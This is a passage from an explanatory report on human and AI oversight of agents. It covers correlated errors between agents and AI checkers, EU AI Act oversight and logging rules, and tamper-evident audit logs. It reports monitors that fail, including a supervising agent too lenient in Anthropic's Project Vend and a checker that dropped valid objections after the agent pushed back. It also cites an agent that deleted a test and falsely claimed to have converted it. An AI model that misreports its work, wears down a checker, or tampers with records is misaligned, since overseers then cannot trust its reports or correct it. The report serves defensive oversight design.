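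Reviewers should be able to refuse an action as easily as they can approve it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system and corrected fewer of the wrong ones when a correction took extra effort. If approving a payment takes one click and refusing it requires a form and a call to the supplier, the clerk will approve doubtful payments. A better design lets the clerk do either with one click and passes refused payments to someone else to investigate.

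Reviewers also need the authority to refuse an action without being overruled. Passi and Singh want organisations to specify who can halt an agent, revoke its credentials, demand a rerun or contest a result, and to give those people time to do this as part of their normal work. At the invoice company, a sales manager couldn't overrule the clerk because a favourite supplier was complaining, and the clerk's bonus wouldn't depend on the number of payments released.

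### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law will require some of this for AI systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. An agent that only pays invoices would probably not count as high-risk.

Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the text of the AI Act's rule on human oversight, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

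- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state

The article has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. The organisation using the system may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This two-person requirement doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. The exception is a large one because a false match could be especially harmful in those areas.

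The EU's July 2026 amendments to the Act mainly changed the timetable and left the wording of Article 14 alone. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they took effect on 27 July and postponed the obligations for many high-risk systems. The obligations now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for those that are part of regulated products.

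Article 26 of the AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Article 12 requires the logs of biometric systems to identify the people who verified each match. Both articles appear in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the law, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

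These rules cover all four of Passi and Singh's conditions to some extent, and the requirement for authority and support should make it harder to scapegoat a reviewer. But Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate, and awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard. The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment knew that the automatic checks were limited and still missed most of the hidden errors. The word "separately" in the two-person rule is promising, but the article doesn't expressly forbid showing the second person the first one's verdict. Given how nurses carried out their required double-checks, an organisation should hide the first verdict from the second person.

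### Reviewing work the reviewer could not have done

An agent may produce work that nobody on the staff could have produced. A reviewer can still check that work if checking it is easier than producing it, which is often the case.

For example, a supplier that has overcharged the invoice company on 20 bills might send a single refund of $8,213.77 without saying which overcharges it covers. There are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible combinations. A clerk couldn't realistically find one that fits by hand, but if the agent proposes seven of the bills, the clerk can add up the seven overcharges in a minute. A matching total doesn't prove that the supplier meant those seven bills, though. With 40 bills there would be about a trillion combinations, and many would match the refund to the cent by chance, so the clerk would have to ask the supplier.

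Tests work in a similar way, because a reviewer can try a program on cases with known answers without knowing how to write the program. The reviewer should use cases where a shortcut gives the wrong result. If one fly moves at 10 millimetres per second and another at 20, their average speed is 15, but an agent that uses one fly's speed for both will report 10 or 20. The reviewer should choose some of the cases after the agent has finished and keep them where the agent can't edit or delete them.

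Recomputation means producing a result again by a separate method and comparing the two results. An accountant might recalculate a tax bill from the original receipts with different software. This finds slips in the calculation, but two methods that share a wrong assumption will agree on the wrong answer. Two methods can also agree by luck. Recomputing the average speed of the original flies would have given a result within the permitted margin of the agent's answer, so it would not have revealed the shortcut.

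For some software and mathematics, the agent can supply a formal proof, and a program called a proof assistant can check every step against fixed logical rules. The reviewer then doesn't have to follow the proof or trust whoever wrote it. Suppose the agent rewrites the payment program and proves that no payment can exceed its approved amount. The clerk's technical colleague only needs to read the statement that was proved and its assumptions, which may fill half a page even if the proof runs to thousands of lines. Reading them still matters, because a program that pays the approved amount twice would satisfy the statement.

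Much work can't be checked in any of these ways. No test can show today whether a ten-year warehouse lease is a good deal. The reviewer can check the parts, such as the rent, the floor area and the break clause, and the company can pay a property expert to judge the rest. If the company can't find anyone able to judge the lease, it shouldn't let the agent sign it.

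## Using AI systems to check other AI systems

The invoice company's clerk can properly check about 1,000 payments a month, which leaves 9,000 that nobody looks at. A second AI system could check all 10,000 within minutes of the agent proposing them, probably for much less than the $4 that each human review costs. Some auditors already work this way. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) describes audit teams whose agents test every transaction instead of a sample.

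The best AI checkers are about as accurate as people at some kinds of checking. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) had 18 models judge, in 2,458 cases, whether a research report or coding session met one requirement. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of met requirements that a checker passes and the share of unmet requirements that it fails. The best scores were 94.7% on research reports and 89.4% on coding sessions. Human labellers averaged 94.5% and 90.5%, and the labelling took about 500 hours.

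But even an accurate checker is worth little if it misses the same bills as the agent.

### How often both miss

Suppose 1,000 of the company's 10,000 monthly bills contain a fault. The agent corrects 900 of them and pays the other 100 wrongly, so it misses 10%. A checker working alone on the same 1,000 bills would also miss 10%. The company needs to know how many faults both would miss.

Let A be 1 if the agent misses a fault and 0 if it doesn't, and let B be the same for the checker. Their miss rates are p_A and p_B. The chance that both miss is the average of the product AB, which equals the product of the averages plus the covariance:

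P(both miss) = p_A p_B + Cov(A, B)

The correlation ρ is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations. For a variable that is either 0 or 1, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), so

P(both miss) = p_A p_B + ρ√(p_A(1 − p_A) p_B(1 − p_B))

When both miss rates are 10%, this is 1% + 9% × ρ.

| Correlation | Faults that both miss | Caught by the checker, out of the agent's 100 wrong payments |
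|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1% | 90 |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 72 |
| 0.44 | 5.0% | 50 |
| 1 | 10% | 0 |

If the company tested this checker on a random selection of faulty bills, it would measure a 90% catch rate in every row. To find out which row applies, the company has to test the checker on mistakes the agent has made.

### Nine judges that count as two

A similar calculation shows how little a large panel of checkers can add. If n checkers have errors with variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. The average of m independent checkers has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent checkers:

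m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Nine checkers with a correlation of 0.44 are equivalent to about two independent checkers (9 ÷ 4.52). Even a thousand would be equivalent to fewer than about 2.3 (1 ÷ 0.44).

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how correlated the errors of nine models were. The models came from seven families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. On RewardBench, where the judges picked the better of two responses, the correlation was 0.44 and the nine were equivalent to 1.99 independent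 judges.

All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair. Majority voting got 72.0% right, barely above the best single judge at 71.8%. Kohli estimates that the vote would have reached about 94% if the judges had the same individual error rates but erred independently. In the other three tests, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points, but an operator would need correct answers to know in advance which judge was best.

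Many of the sentence pairs were ambiguous, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings. But ambiguity can't explain most of the result, because on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.67 independent judges. People's errors are also correlated, but less strongly. Kohli estimates that ten human answers are equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones.

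### Programs that fail together

Software engineers once hoped to make software reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and taking a majority vote on the outputs, as with von Neumann's three copies. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently.

Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile, and they were not allowed to discuss it with each other. After passing 200 acceptance tests, each program ran on a million more, and 23 of the 27 succeeded on more than 99.9% of them. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 tests. This happened on 1,255 tests, and on two of those, eight programs failed at once.

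Students at both universities made the shared mistakes. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student checked for only one of these angles. About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that testing may remove the unusual mistakes and leave the ones that many people make. An AI checker may face a similar problem, because the only faults left for it to find are those the agent failed to notice.

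Supporters of the method disputed the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of making inaccurate statements about it. Their original conclusion applied only to one small program, and they claimed that voting might be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that it was useless.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents. They tried 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the acceptance tests. Two or more of these failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently. One task was to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points,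 which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Programs written in different languages by different companies' agents failed on exactly the same inputs.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three. But one very bad program, with 10,469 failures, accounts for more than half of the single-program failures. Without it, the average would have been about 173. The worst group of three still failed 419 times. Voting therefore protects well against one bad program but much less well against a mistake that several programs share.

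### How similar are today's models?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes grow more similar as the models become more capable. An operator who upgrades both the agent and the checker might therefore get fewer errors but catch a smaller share of them.

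The correlation between models' errors varies a great deal by task. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. It gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but those figures come from other research, so the comparison is rough. Some of the correlation may also come from surprising events, which can make every forecaster wrong at once.

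The errors of an agent and its checker may be less correlated when the checker tests the work against a specific requirement. Peng and colleagues found that three leading models shared only 16% of their errors on research reports and 21% on coding sessions. If these figures are the errors two models both made as a share of the errors either made, two models with independent errors and 10% error rates would share about 5%. At those error rates, the measured overlaps correspond to a correlation of roughly 0.2 to 0.27. That is still well above zero, but a checker with this correlation would catch about 66 to 72 of the invoice agent's 100 wrong payments instead of 50.

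### When more checkers help

Suppose the company lets any one of several checkers stop a payment. A wrong payment then goes out only if all of them miss it. Reliability engineers have long modelled such failures by separating shared causes from individual ones. Ghanem and Al-Bander apply this model to AI checkers as part of a scheme for grading how independent audits are.

In this model, something that all the parties share makes every one of them miss a fault with probability γ. The cause could be the language model itself or the tool that reads the bills. Otherwise, each party misses the fault independently with probability q. The chance that all k parties miss it, counting the agent as one, is

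P(all miss) = γ + (1 − γ)qᵏ

Adding checkers makes it less likely that every party misses a failure independently, but it doesn't reduce γ, the probability that a common cause makes them all miss it. If each party misses 10% of failures and the correlation between their misses is 0.44, γ is about 4.6%, so the common cause accounts for nearly half of each party's misses.

The same correlation could also arise without any shared blind spot, because some faults are simply harder to see than others. Ghanem and Al-Bander compare the two explanations, and I have added independence for contrast:

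| Parties, including the agent | Independent errors | Common cause | Faults of varying difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 4.94% | 4.94% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 4.65% | 3.20% |
| 9 | One in a billion | 4.64% | 0.94% |

The two explanations make the same prediction for the first checker but very different predictions for the rest, so measuring the correlation between pairs can't show whether a third checker is worth adding.

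Kohli's data fit varying item difficulty much better than a common cause of error. Each of his nine judges was wrong on about 32% of items, and their errors had a correlation of 0.39. At those values, a common cause would make all nine wrong on about 16% of items, while a standard model of varying difficulty predicts about 4.7%. The actual figure was 5.1%. But those judges came from seven model families. Nine copies of one model, reading bills through one tool, could easily share a real blind spot.

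Having the same model vote repeatedly helps only a little. Peng and colleagues found that most of the gain came within the first three to five votes, because further votes can't correct a mistake the model makes consistently.

### Anthropic's supervising agent

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small shop in the company's offices, run by an AI agent called Claudius. In the first phase, Claudius lost money, partly by giving staff unwise discounts. For the second phase, Anthropic added a supervising agent, Seymour Cash, which ran on the same model as Claudius. Seymour Cash set sales targets, and Claudius needed its approval for financial decisions.

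Discounts fell by about 80%, and Claudius gave away half as many items. Cash also refused more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers, but it approved about eight times as many, tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. Anthropic concludes that the shop may have made money despite Cash's supervision.

The supervisor approved eight requests for every one it denied, but most of the requests may have been reasonable, so the ratio doesn't prove that it was too lenient. A clearer example of a shared blind spot came when an employee proposed a contract to buy onions at a fixed price in the future. Both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

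Required procedures seemed to work better. Anthropic prompted Claudius to research the price and delivery time of a new product before making an offer. Prices tended to go up and waits got longer, but the offers became more realistic.

The improvement can't be credited to the procedures alone, because Anthropic didn't run this as a controlled experiment. Between the phases it replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, rewrote the instructions and added tools, including one that showed Claudius what each item had cost. There was also no clean break between the phases, and staff had begun to tire of pressing for deals. Anthropic also suspects that training models to be helpful caused many of the bad decisions. If so, a supervisor model from another developer might have been lenient too, since that developer probably also trained it to be helpful.

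### A different model

Models tend to accept solutions that resemble their own reasoning. The easiest remedy is probably to use a different model as the checker. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) finds that checking by a model from another family often helps more than checking by the same model or a closely related one.

Using a checker from a different company may help only a little. In Kohli's main test, the correlation was about 0.44 for pairs of models from the same company and averaged 0.39 for pairs from different companies. The three most correlated pairs all came from different companies, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro highest at 0.60. An operator should therefore test possible checkers on the agent's mistakes instead of choosing one by company.

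Changing the model also changes the errors it makes, including false alarms. On coding sessions, Peng and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 often treated optional conditions as requirements, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes overlooked missing steps. Telling a model to be strict doesn't reliably fix this, since a strict prompt raised one model's score on coding sessions by 11.8 points and lowered another's by 9.2.

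When either of two checkers can stop a payment, they raise more false alarms if their errors are independent. If each wrongly stops 5% of correct payments, together they stop 9.75% when their errors are independent and about 7.7% when the errors have a correlation of 0.44. The company catches more wrong payments with independent checkers but also annoys more suppliers by stopping correct ones.

### Different evidence

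Two very different models can make the same mistake if they read the same bad scan. The checker therefore needs its own records, just as the auditors of Dixon, Illinois, needed records that hadn't been written by Rita Crundwell, the comptroller who was embezzling from the city.

A checker can also miss errors because it fetches records with the same tool as the agent. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a register of web pages in which 74 readings had stopped at exactly the reading tool's size limit. If the invoice agent's tool similarly drops everything after page two, a checker that uses it won't see a credit note on page three, whichever model the checker runs on.

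Extra evidence causes new false alarms because honest records often disagree. For example, a supplier may bill for 100 chairs when the warehouse has received only 60, with the rest due on Thursday. The company can reduce these alarms by having the checker wait for the second delivery, but that means holding the payment longer.

### Fixed rules and recomputation

Ordinary software can make some checks without any language model. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, tested this on 9,930 computer commands, of which 1,986 were valid. The simplest checks asked whether a command was grammatically correct and whether the program it named existed:

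| Check | Invalid commands caught | Valid commands stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar and program name | 50.0% | 0% |
| The same, plus every option | 95.8% | 10.0% |
| The same, but skipping ambiguous options | 95.8% | 7.0% |

The full check typically took about 2.5 milliseconds per command. All of its false alarms came from real options missing from the list the software had extracted from the help pages. Althoubi recommends blocking commands that fail the exact checks and only warning about suspicious options. The invoice company's gate could similarly block a payment to an account that isn't on file and flag one with an unusual description for the clerk.

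The catch rates depend on the mix of errors, which may be different for real agents. Althoubi made equal numbers of four kinds of invalid command, and the exact checks catch all the commands of two kinds and none of the other two. The rules also don't check whether a valid command is the one the user wanted.

Recomputation has a similar limit. Software that adds up a bill again raises no false alarms if it handles tax and rounding correctly, but it will also confirm the total of a bill for goods that nobody ordered.

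AI agents may not be good at writing the rules used to check other agents' work. *VerifierBench* (2026) tested how well 36 combinations of models and settings could write programs that check work. For every combination, the programs were worse at accepting valid work than at rejecting invalid work. Most of the false alarms the benchmark analysed came from programs that rejected everything.

Published checking programs tend to err by accepting work they should reject. *Veritas* (2026) examined the programs for 146 customer service tasks in τ²-bench and confirmed weaknesses in 57. For 33 of these tasks, the program rejected an agent that did nothing, but it accepted a slightly wrong result. For the other 24, the program's database comparison passed an agent that did nothing. Before relying on a new rule, an operator should test it on some correct payments, some slightly wrong ones and a case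 where the agent did nothing.

### A verdict before the explanation

An agent's explanation can weaken a checker's judgment even after the checker has found the problem. *Who Audits the Auditors?*, an experiment published on the blog Strange Loop Canon, used 150 borderline cases about purchasing, access permissions and the disclosure of a model's weaknesses. In each case, one AI system had some evidence for its decision but not enough to satisfy the policy. A second system gave a private verdict. In most versions, the first system then replied, and the second gave a final verdict.

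The checker wrongly approved none of 25 cases when it received no reply to its objections. When it did receive a reply, it switched from objecting to approving in about 12% of cases, even though the reply contained no new evidence. It often mentioned the gap in the evidence but approved the decision anyway, with a caveat. Reminding it to stay independent and rely on evidence cut the rate of these reversals to 4%.

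The group without replies had only 25 cases. If its true rate of wrong approvals were also 12%, there would still be about a 4% chance of seeing none. The evidence points in the expected direction, but a larger test would be worthwhile and easy to run.

The experiment can't measure false alarms because no case deserved approval. A checker that rejected everything would have scored perfectly. In practice, some explanations are correct, such as when a $7,000 bill exceeds a $6,000 order because a manager agreed to buy an extra shelf. The blog suggests that a checker should change its verdict only if it receives new evidence or explains why its original objection no longer applies. The company could record the checker's first verdict, then let the agent submit the manager's email but not a more persuasive account of the same facts. This rule will sometimes reject a good argument that needs no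 new evidence, so a person should decide those cases.

### Checking every invoice payment

Suppose the company's AI checker flags 10% of correct payments, in line with the better scores on coding sessions. Of 9,900 correct payments, it would flag 990. The company could stop every flagged payment or have the clerk review the flags. With the same figures as before ($4 a review, an 80% catch rate for the clerk, 5% false alarms at $50 each and $300 per missed error), the options compare as follows:

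| Option | Wrong payments stopped | Correct payments stopped | Total per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0 | 0 | $30,000 |
| Clerk reviews the riskiest 1,000 | 48 | 47 | $21,950 |
| AI checks all and stops what it flags, correlation 0.44 | 50 | 990 | $64,500 |
| AI checks all and the clerk reviews its flags, correlation 0.44 | 40 | about 50 | $24,635 |
| The same, with independent errors | 72 | about 50 | $15,195 |

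These totals leave out the cost of running the AI checker and the rare large frauds. Letting the AI checker stop payments by itself costs more than having no check. When the clerk reviews the flags, the AI checker beats the clerk's usual selection only if it flags at least 62 of the agent's 100 wrong payments, which requires a correlation below about 0.32.

The clerk's catch rate could also fall. Even with independent errors, about 92% of the flagged payments would be correct, and a clerk who sees mostly false alarms may start to dismiss flags. The company should therefore use the fixed rules where it can, then tune the AI checker to flag fewer payments. It should also ask the checker one question at a time, such as whether the supplier delivered everything on the bill. When Peng and colleagues put four or five requirements about a coding session into one request, every model they tested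 became less accurate, often by more than ten points.

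## Keeping records that show what an agent did

Suppose a supplier phones in June about a $9,000 bill that the invoice company's books show as paid in March. Since then the company has upgraded the agent's model and changed two of the gate's rules, and the clerk who reviewed the payment has left, so whoever investigates has only the records to work from.

### What an investigator needs

A good record lets a stranger reconstruct the payment without asking anyone who was there. For the March payment, it would answer six questions:

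| Question | Example | Best source |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent acted? | The preparing agent, with the versions of its model and instructions | The software that starts the agent |
| On whose authority? | The finance manager's standing order to pay matched bills | The gate |
| What did it see? | The bill, the order and the delivery record as they stood that morning | The mail server and the warehouse |
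| What did it do? | Proposed $9,000 to the account ending 4471 | The gate |
| Which rule allowed it? | The March version of the rule that the account must match the supplier record | The gate |
| What changed? | $9,000 left the company's account | The bank |

It is easy to forget to record which version of an agent was running. Without that record, someone investigating a bill that the agent mishandled in March might give the same bill to the June version, see it handled correctly, and wrongly conclude that the agent was not at fault.

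Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, group such requirements into five dimensions:

- Action recoverability is whether an auditor can tell what happened. A log that lists every database query but omits what the agent asked and what it got back covers all the actions without making any of them recoverable.
- Lifecycle coverage is whether the record includes the context. In the paper's example, an agent emails confidential information to an outsider. A policy check had blocked its first draft, and a person approved the second. An auditor who sees only the final email can't tell that the agent was retrying after a refusal.
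- Policy checkability is whether the record can settle if the agent followed the rules.
- Responsibility attribution is whether an auditor can trace an action back through every tool and agent to the person who requested it.
- Evidence integrity is whether anyone has reason to trust the record.

A log can show whether a rule was followed only if it records the facts the rule depends on. The invoice company requires a phone call before any payment above $50,000. If the log has no field for the call, an investigator can't tell whether staff followed the rule, even with a perfect record of every payment. Before the agent starts work, the company should check, for each rule, that the log has a field for every fact the rule depends on.

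### Why the agent shouldn't write the record

The agent in Zhang's study that deleted a test and then claimed to have converted it would presumably have written the same thing in a log. An honest agent's log isn't much more reliable. If the agent misread the account number on the bill, its report will contain the misread number and so match the payment despite the error.

The ordinary software around the agent, rather than the agent itself, should write the record. The gate logs each proposal as it arrives, and the payment program logs each transfer as it happens. Guidance that Jing cites also favours recording each event at the time over reconstructing everything when the job finishes. If the agent crashes halfway through, the company still has a record of the first half.

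The agent's explanation is worth keeping, as long as the log labels it as the agent's. The explanation might help an investigator find a page the agent misread.

### A chain of three entries

An administrator, or an agent that has found a password, could still edit the log afterwards. A tamper-evident log exposes such edits with digests, the short fingerprints that the gate also uses to tie an approval to one exact payment. H denotes the function that computes a digest, and e₁, e₂ and e₃ denote three log entries.

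1. The software writes the first entry and stores its digest, h₁ = H(e₁).
2. It combines the second entry with the first digest and stores the digest of both, h₂ = H(h₁, e₂).
3. It does the same for the third entry, h₃ = H(h₂, e₃).

With invented four-character digests (real ones are often 64 characters long), the log might look like this:

| Entry | Content | Digest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gate approves $9,000 to account 4471 | a3f1 |
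| 2 | Payment program sends $9,000 to account 4471 | 7c09 |
| 3 | Bank confirms the transfer | e25b |

Suppose somebody later changes the account in entry 2 to 8820. An auditor who recomputes the digests gets, say, 19d4 for entry 2 instead of 7c09, and knows that something in the first two entries has changed.

A thief who knows this and can write to the whole log can change entry 2, recompute the digests for entries 2 and 3, and leave a chain that passes every test. Deleting entry 3 is even easier, because the first two entries are a valid chain on their own.

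### Outside witnesses

To fix this, the company could give the latest digest to someone outside its control, such as by sending it every hour to its outside accountant. The accountant would then have e25b, which wouldn't match the last digest in the thief's rewritten chain. The accountant doesn't need to see any bills, and the digest takes up almost no space.

This protects only the entries made before the last digest the accountant received. A thief who acts at 10:05 and rewrites the log at 10:40 can escape notice if the next digest goes out at 11:00. To detect tampering, someone also has to compare the accountant's digests with the log from time to time.

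Checking a long chain is slow because the auditor has to recompute every digest after the entry being checked. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach arrange the digests in a tree instead. Outside auditors can then demand proof that a particular entry is still in the log and that the current log is consistent with the one they saw earlier. In a tree of a million entries, proving that an entry is present takes about 20 digests. Their system handled more than 1,750 new events a second, far more than the invoice company would need.

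Nian and colleagues rate the integrity of a log on a four-level scale that ends with signatures. Outside witnessing deserves its own row:

| Protection | What it adds | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Any change |
| Append-only storage | Blocks deletion and reordering | Changes by anyone who can get around the block |
| Hash chain | Exposes edits to earlier entries | A full rewrite, or removal of the newest entries |
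| Digital signatures | Expose a rewrite by anyone without the signing key | A rewrite by someone who has the key |
| Outside witness | Exposes any change to entries it has already covered | Changes made before the next digest |

None of these protections can detect an entry that was false when the software wrote it. If a scanner misreads $1,500 as $7,500 and the gate logs $7,500, the chain will preserve the wrong figure. Crosby and Wallach assume that the programs sending entries to the log are honest, and their guarantee covers only events recorded before the log itself was compromised. Signing an old log doesn't help either because, as Nian and colleagues point out, a signature can't certify that nobody altered the log before it was signed.

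A hash chain would not have exposed Rita Crundwell's forged invoices, because it only detects changes made after a record is stored. The invoice company should therefore store the original bill from the mail server next to the agent's reading of it.

### Unaltered but incomplete

A log can also be missing entries that nobody deleted. When Jing ran tests one at a time, the log contained all the expected entries for every action. When several processes wrote to it at once, some entries vanished:

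| Processes writing at once | Entries lost |
|---|---|
| 2 | 9.66% |
| 4 | 21.93% |
| 8 | 31.32% |

Another 12 lines were garbled. The software that read the log skipped malformed lines without warning, so an auditor would not have known about them unless a separate program counted them.

When each action needs several entries, losing a small share of entries can leave a much larger share of actions with incomplete records. Jing calls for four entries per action: the decision, the execution, the receipt and the closing entry. If the losses were independent, losing 9.66% of entries would leave about 67% of actions with all four, and losing 31.32% would leave about 22%.

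A hash chain might not reveal missing entries. If the software computes the digests from the entries that reached the file, they will all match, and the outside accountant will hold a valid digest of an incomplete log. Tamper evidence shows only that nobody has changed the log since the software wrote it, so checking that the log is complete requires separate tests.

Jing fixed the loss of entries by making each process wait its turn, write its entry in one operation and confirm that the entry had reached the disk. No entries were lost in five repetitions with up to eight processes, though each write took about 4.5 times as long. That slowdown seems acceptable for a payment system, where a few extra milliseconds matter little.

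An operator can look for missing entries in two ways. If each program numbers its own entries, a jump from 57 to 59 shows that entry 58 is missing. The company can also compare the log with the bank's statement, which would reveal a payment that never produced an entry, such as one that staff uploaded from a spreadsheet during an outage. The bank has no record of proposals that the gate refused, so the company has to rely on the numbering to find missing entries for those.

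### Before, during and after the action

Nian and colleagues divide the tools for making agents auditable into three classes, and test one tool from each. Detection tools inspect the agent's code before anyone uses it. They can reveal a missing log or approval step, but can't show what the agent will do. Enforcement tools intercept each action, allow or block it, and record the decision. Recovery tools reconstruct events afterwards from surviving evidence, but can't restore facts that nobody stored.

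For detection, they scanned six well-known open-source agent projects and found 617 security problems, 269 of them critical. Nearly two thirds involved tools that accept a model's input without validating it. The team argues that projects that neglect basic security are unlikely to keep trustworthy records. That is plausible, but the scan looked for security flaws and didn't measure the records. Only 134 of the findings were in the scanner's highest confidence tier. When the team used a later version of the scanner on OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, automatic sorting classed 615 of 680 findings as probable false alarms.

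A program called Aegis checked each tool call before it ran and kept a signed hash chain of its decisions. It blocked all 48 attacks that the researchers had selected and wrongly stopped 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). It typically added a delay of 8.3 milliseconds, compared with the 1 to 30 seconds a language model takes to respond. A perfect score on only 48 attacks is still consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 6%, and an attacker who knew the rules might succeed more often.

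A 1.2% false alarm rate would stop about 119 of the invoice company's correct payments a month, at a cost of nearly $6,000. The company could avoid these false alarms by using such a program only to record calls, without blocking any. Aegis logs which agent made a call, but not the whole chain of agents that led to it.

The recovery test covered the worst case, where the logs are gone and only the agents' final text remains. The method slightly biases each agent's choice of words in a secret pattern, so that an auditor with the key can later tell which agent wrote which part. In groups of four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of the text correctly. In a harsher test that stripped out every agent identifier, it attributed only 21.5% to 24.5% correctly. Random guessing among four to six agents would be right 17% to 25% of the time, but rival methods scored 0% to 4.2%, which suggests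 that the measure requires more than naming the right agent. Even correct attribution of the text doesn't establish who sent a payment or whether a rule allowed it.

The team built all three tools itself and has not yet fully audited a system. The results are good evidence that proper logging is fast enough to be practical, but much weaker evidence about whether an auditor could use the logs to reach the right verdict.

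### Volume, search and privacy

At four log entries per payment, the invoice company's 10,000 monthly payments produce 40,000 entries a month, or 480,000 a year. That much text is cheap to store but can be slow to search.

Jing's gate originally read through the whole log whenever it needed an earlier entry. With 50,000 entries, which the invoice company would reach in about five weeks, finding the oldest took 676 milliseconds and finding a recent one took 164. Searching backwards from the end cut the time for recent entries to 0.83 milliseconds, but the oldest still took 228. If that time grows in proportion to the log, it would reach about 2.2 seconds after a year. These delays matter because the gate has to search the log before each payment to check that nobody has already used the approval. An attacker could also slow the system down by repeatedly asking about old approvals. An index,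 which stores the location of each entry, should solve most of this, and the company should build one before the log gets long.

Privacy is a harder problem, because a log that contains everything the agent saw also contains bank details, prices and perhaps employees' home addresses, which makes it attractive to thieves. European data protection law also requires organisations to keep no more personal data than they need. Nian and colleagues acknowledge this conflict and list possible remedies, such as redaction and restricted access, but they do not test whether the remaining record would satisfy an auditor.

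One workable compromise is to keep the documents in a separate encrypted store and put only their digests in the log. The company can then delete a bill it no longer has a reason to keep without breaking the chain. Short pieces of data need extra care because a computer could try every possible value, such as all 100 million eight-digit account numbers, until one matched the digest. Adding a long random value to each number before computing the digest prevents this, as long as the company deletes the random value along with the number. Passwords and access keys should never enter the log.

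### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

*Article 12* of the AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires that high-risk AI systems be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification systems, whose logs must include the times of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the match. It doesn't require tamper-evident logs for any system.

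The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* requires organisations that use these systems to keep the automatic logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions must keep the logs with the records that financial services law already requires.

The July 2026 amendments (Official Journal of the European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026) postponed both duties and the human oversight rules to December 2027 at the earliest, but did not change the wording of either duty. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) warns companies not to count on another extension, since the dates no longer depend on when technical standards are ready. The Commission can limit the Article 12 duty for some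 regulated products if other EU law protects people at least as well.

The Act also has a large exemption for older systems. A system in use before the relevant date falls under the rules only if its design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A private company that installs a recruitment agent in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design could therefore run it for years without any logging duty under the Act.

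Paying invoices isn't among the high-risk uses that Legal 500 lists, so the invoice company can probably choose how long to keep its logs. Six months would be too short, because the typical fraud in ACFE's survey lasted a year, and the first half of the evidence would be gone by the time the fraud ended. It would make more sense to keep the payment log for as long as the accounts it supports, and to delete the copies of bills and emails earlier where the law allows.

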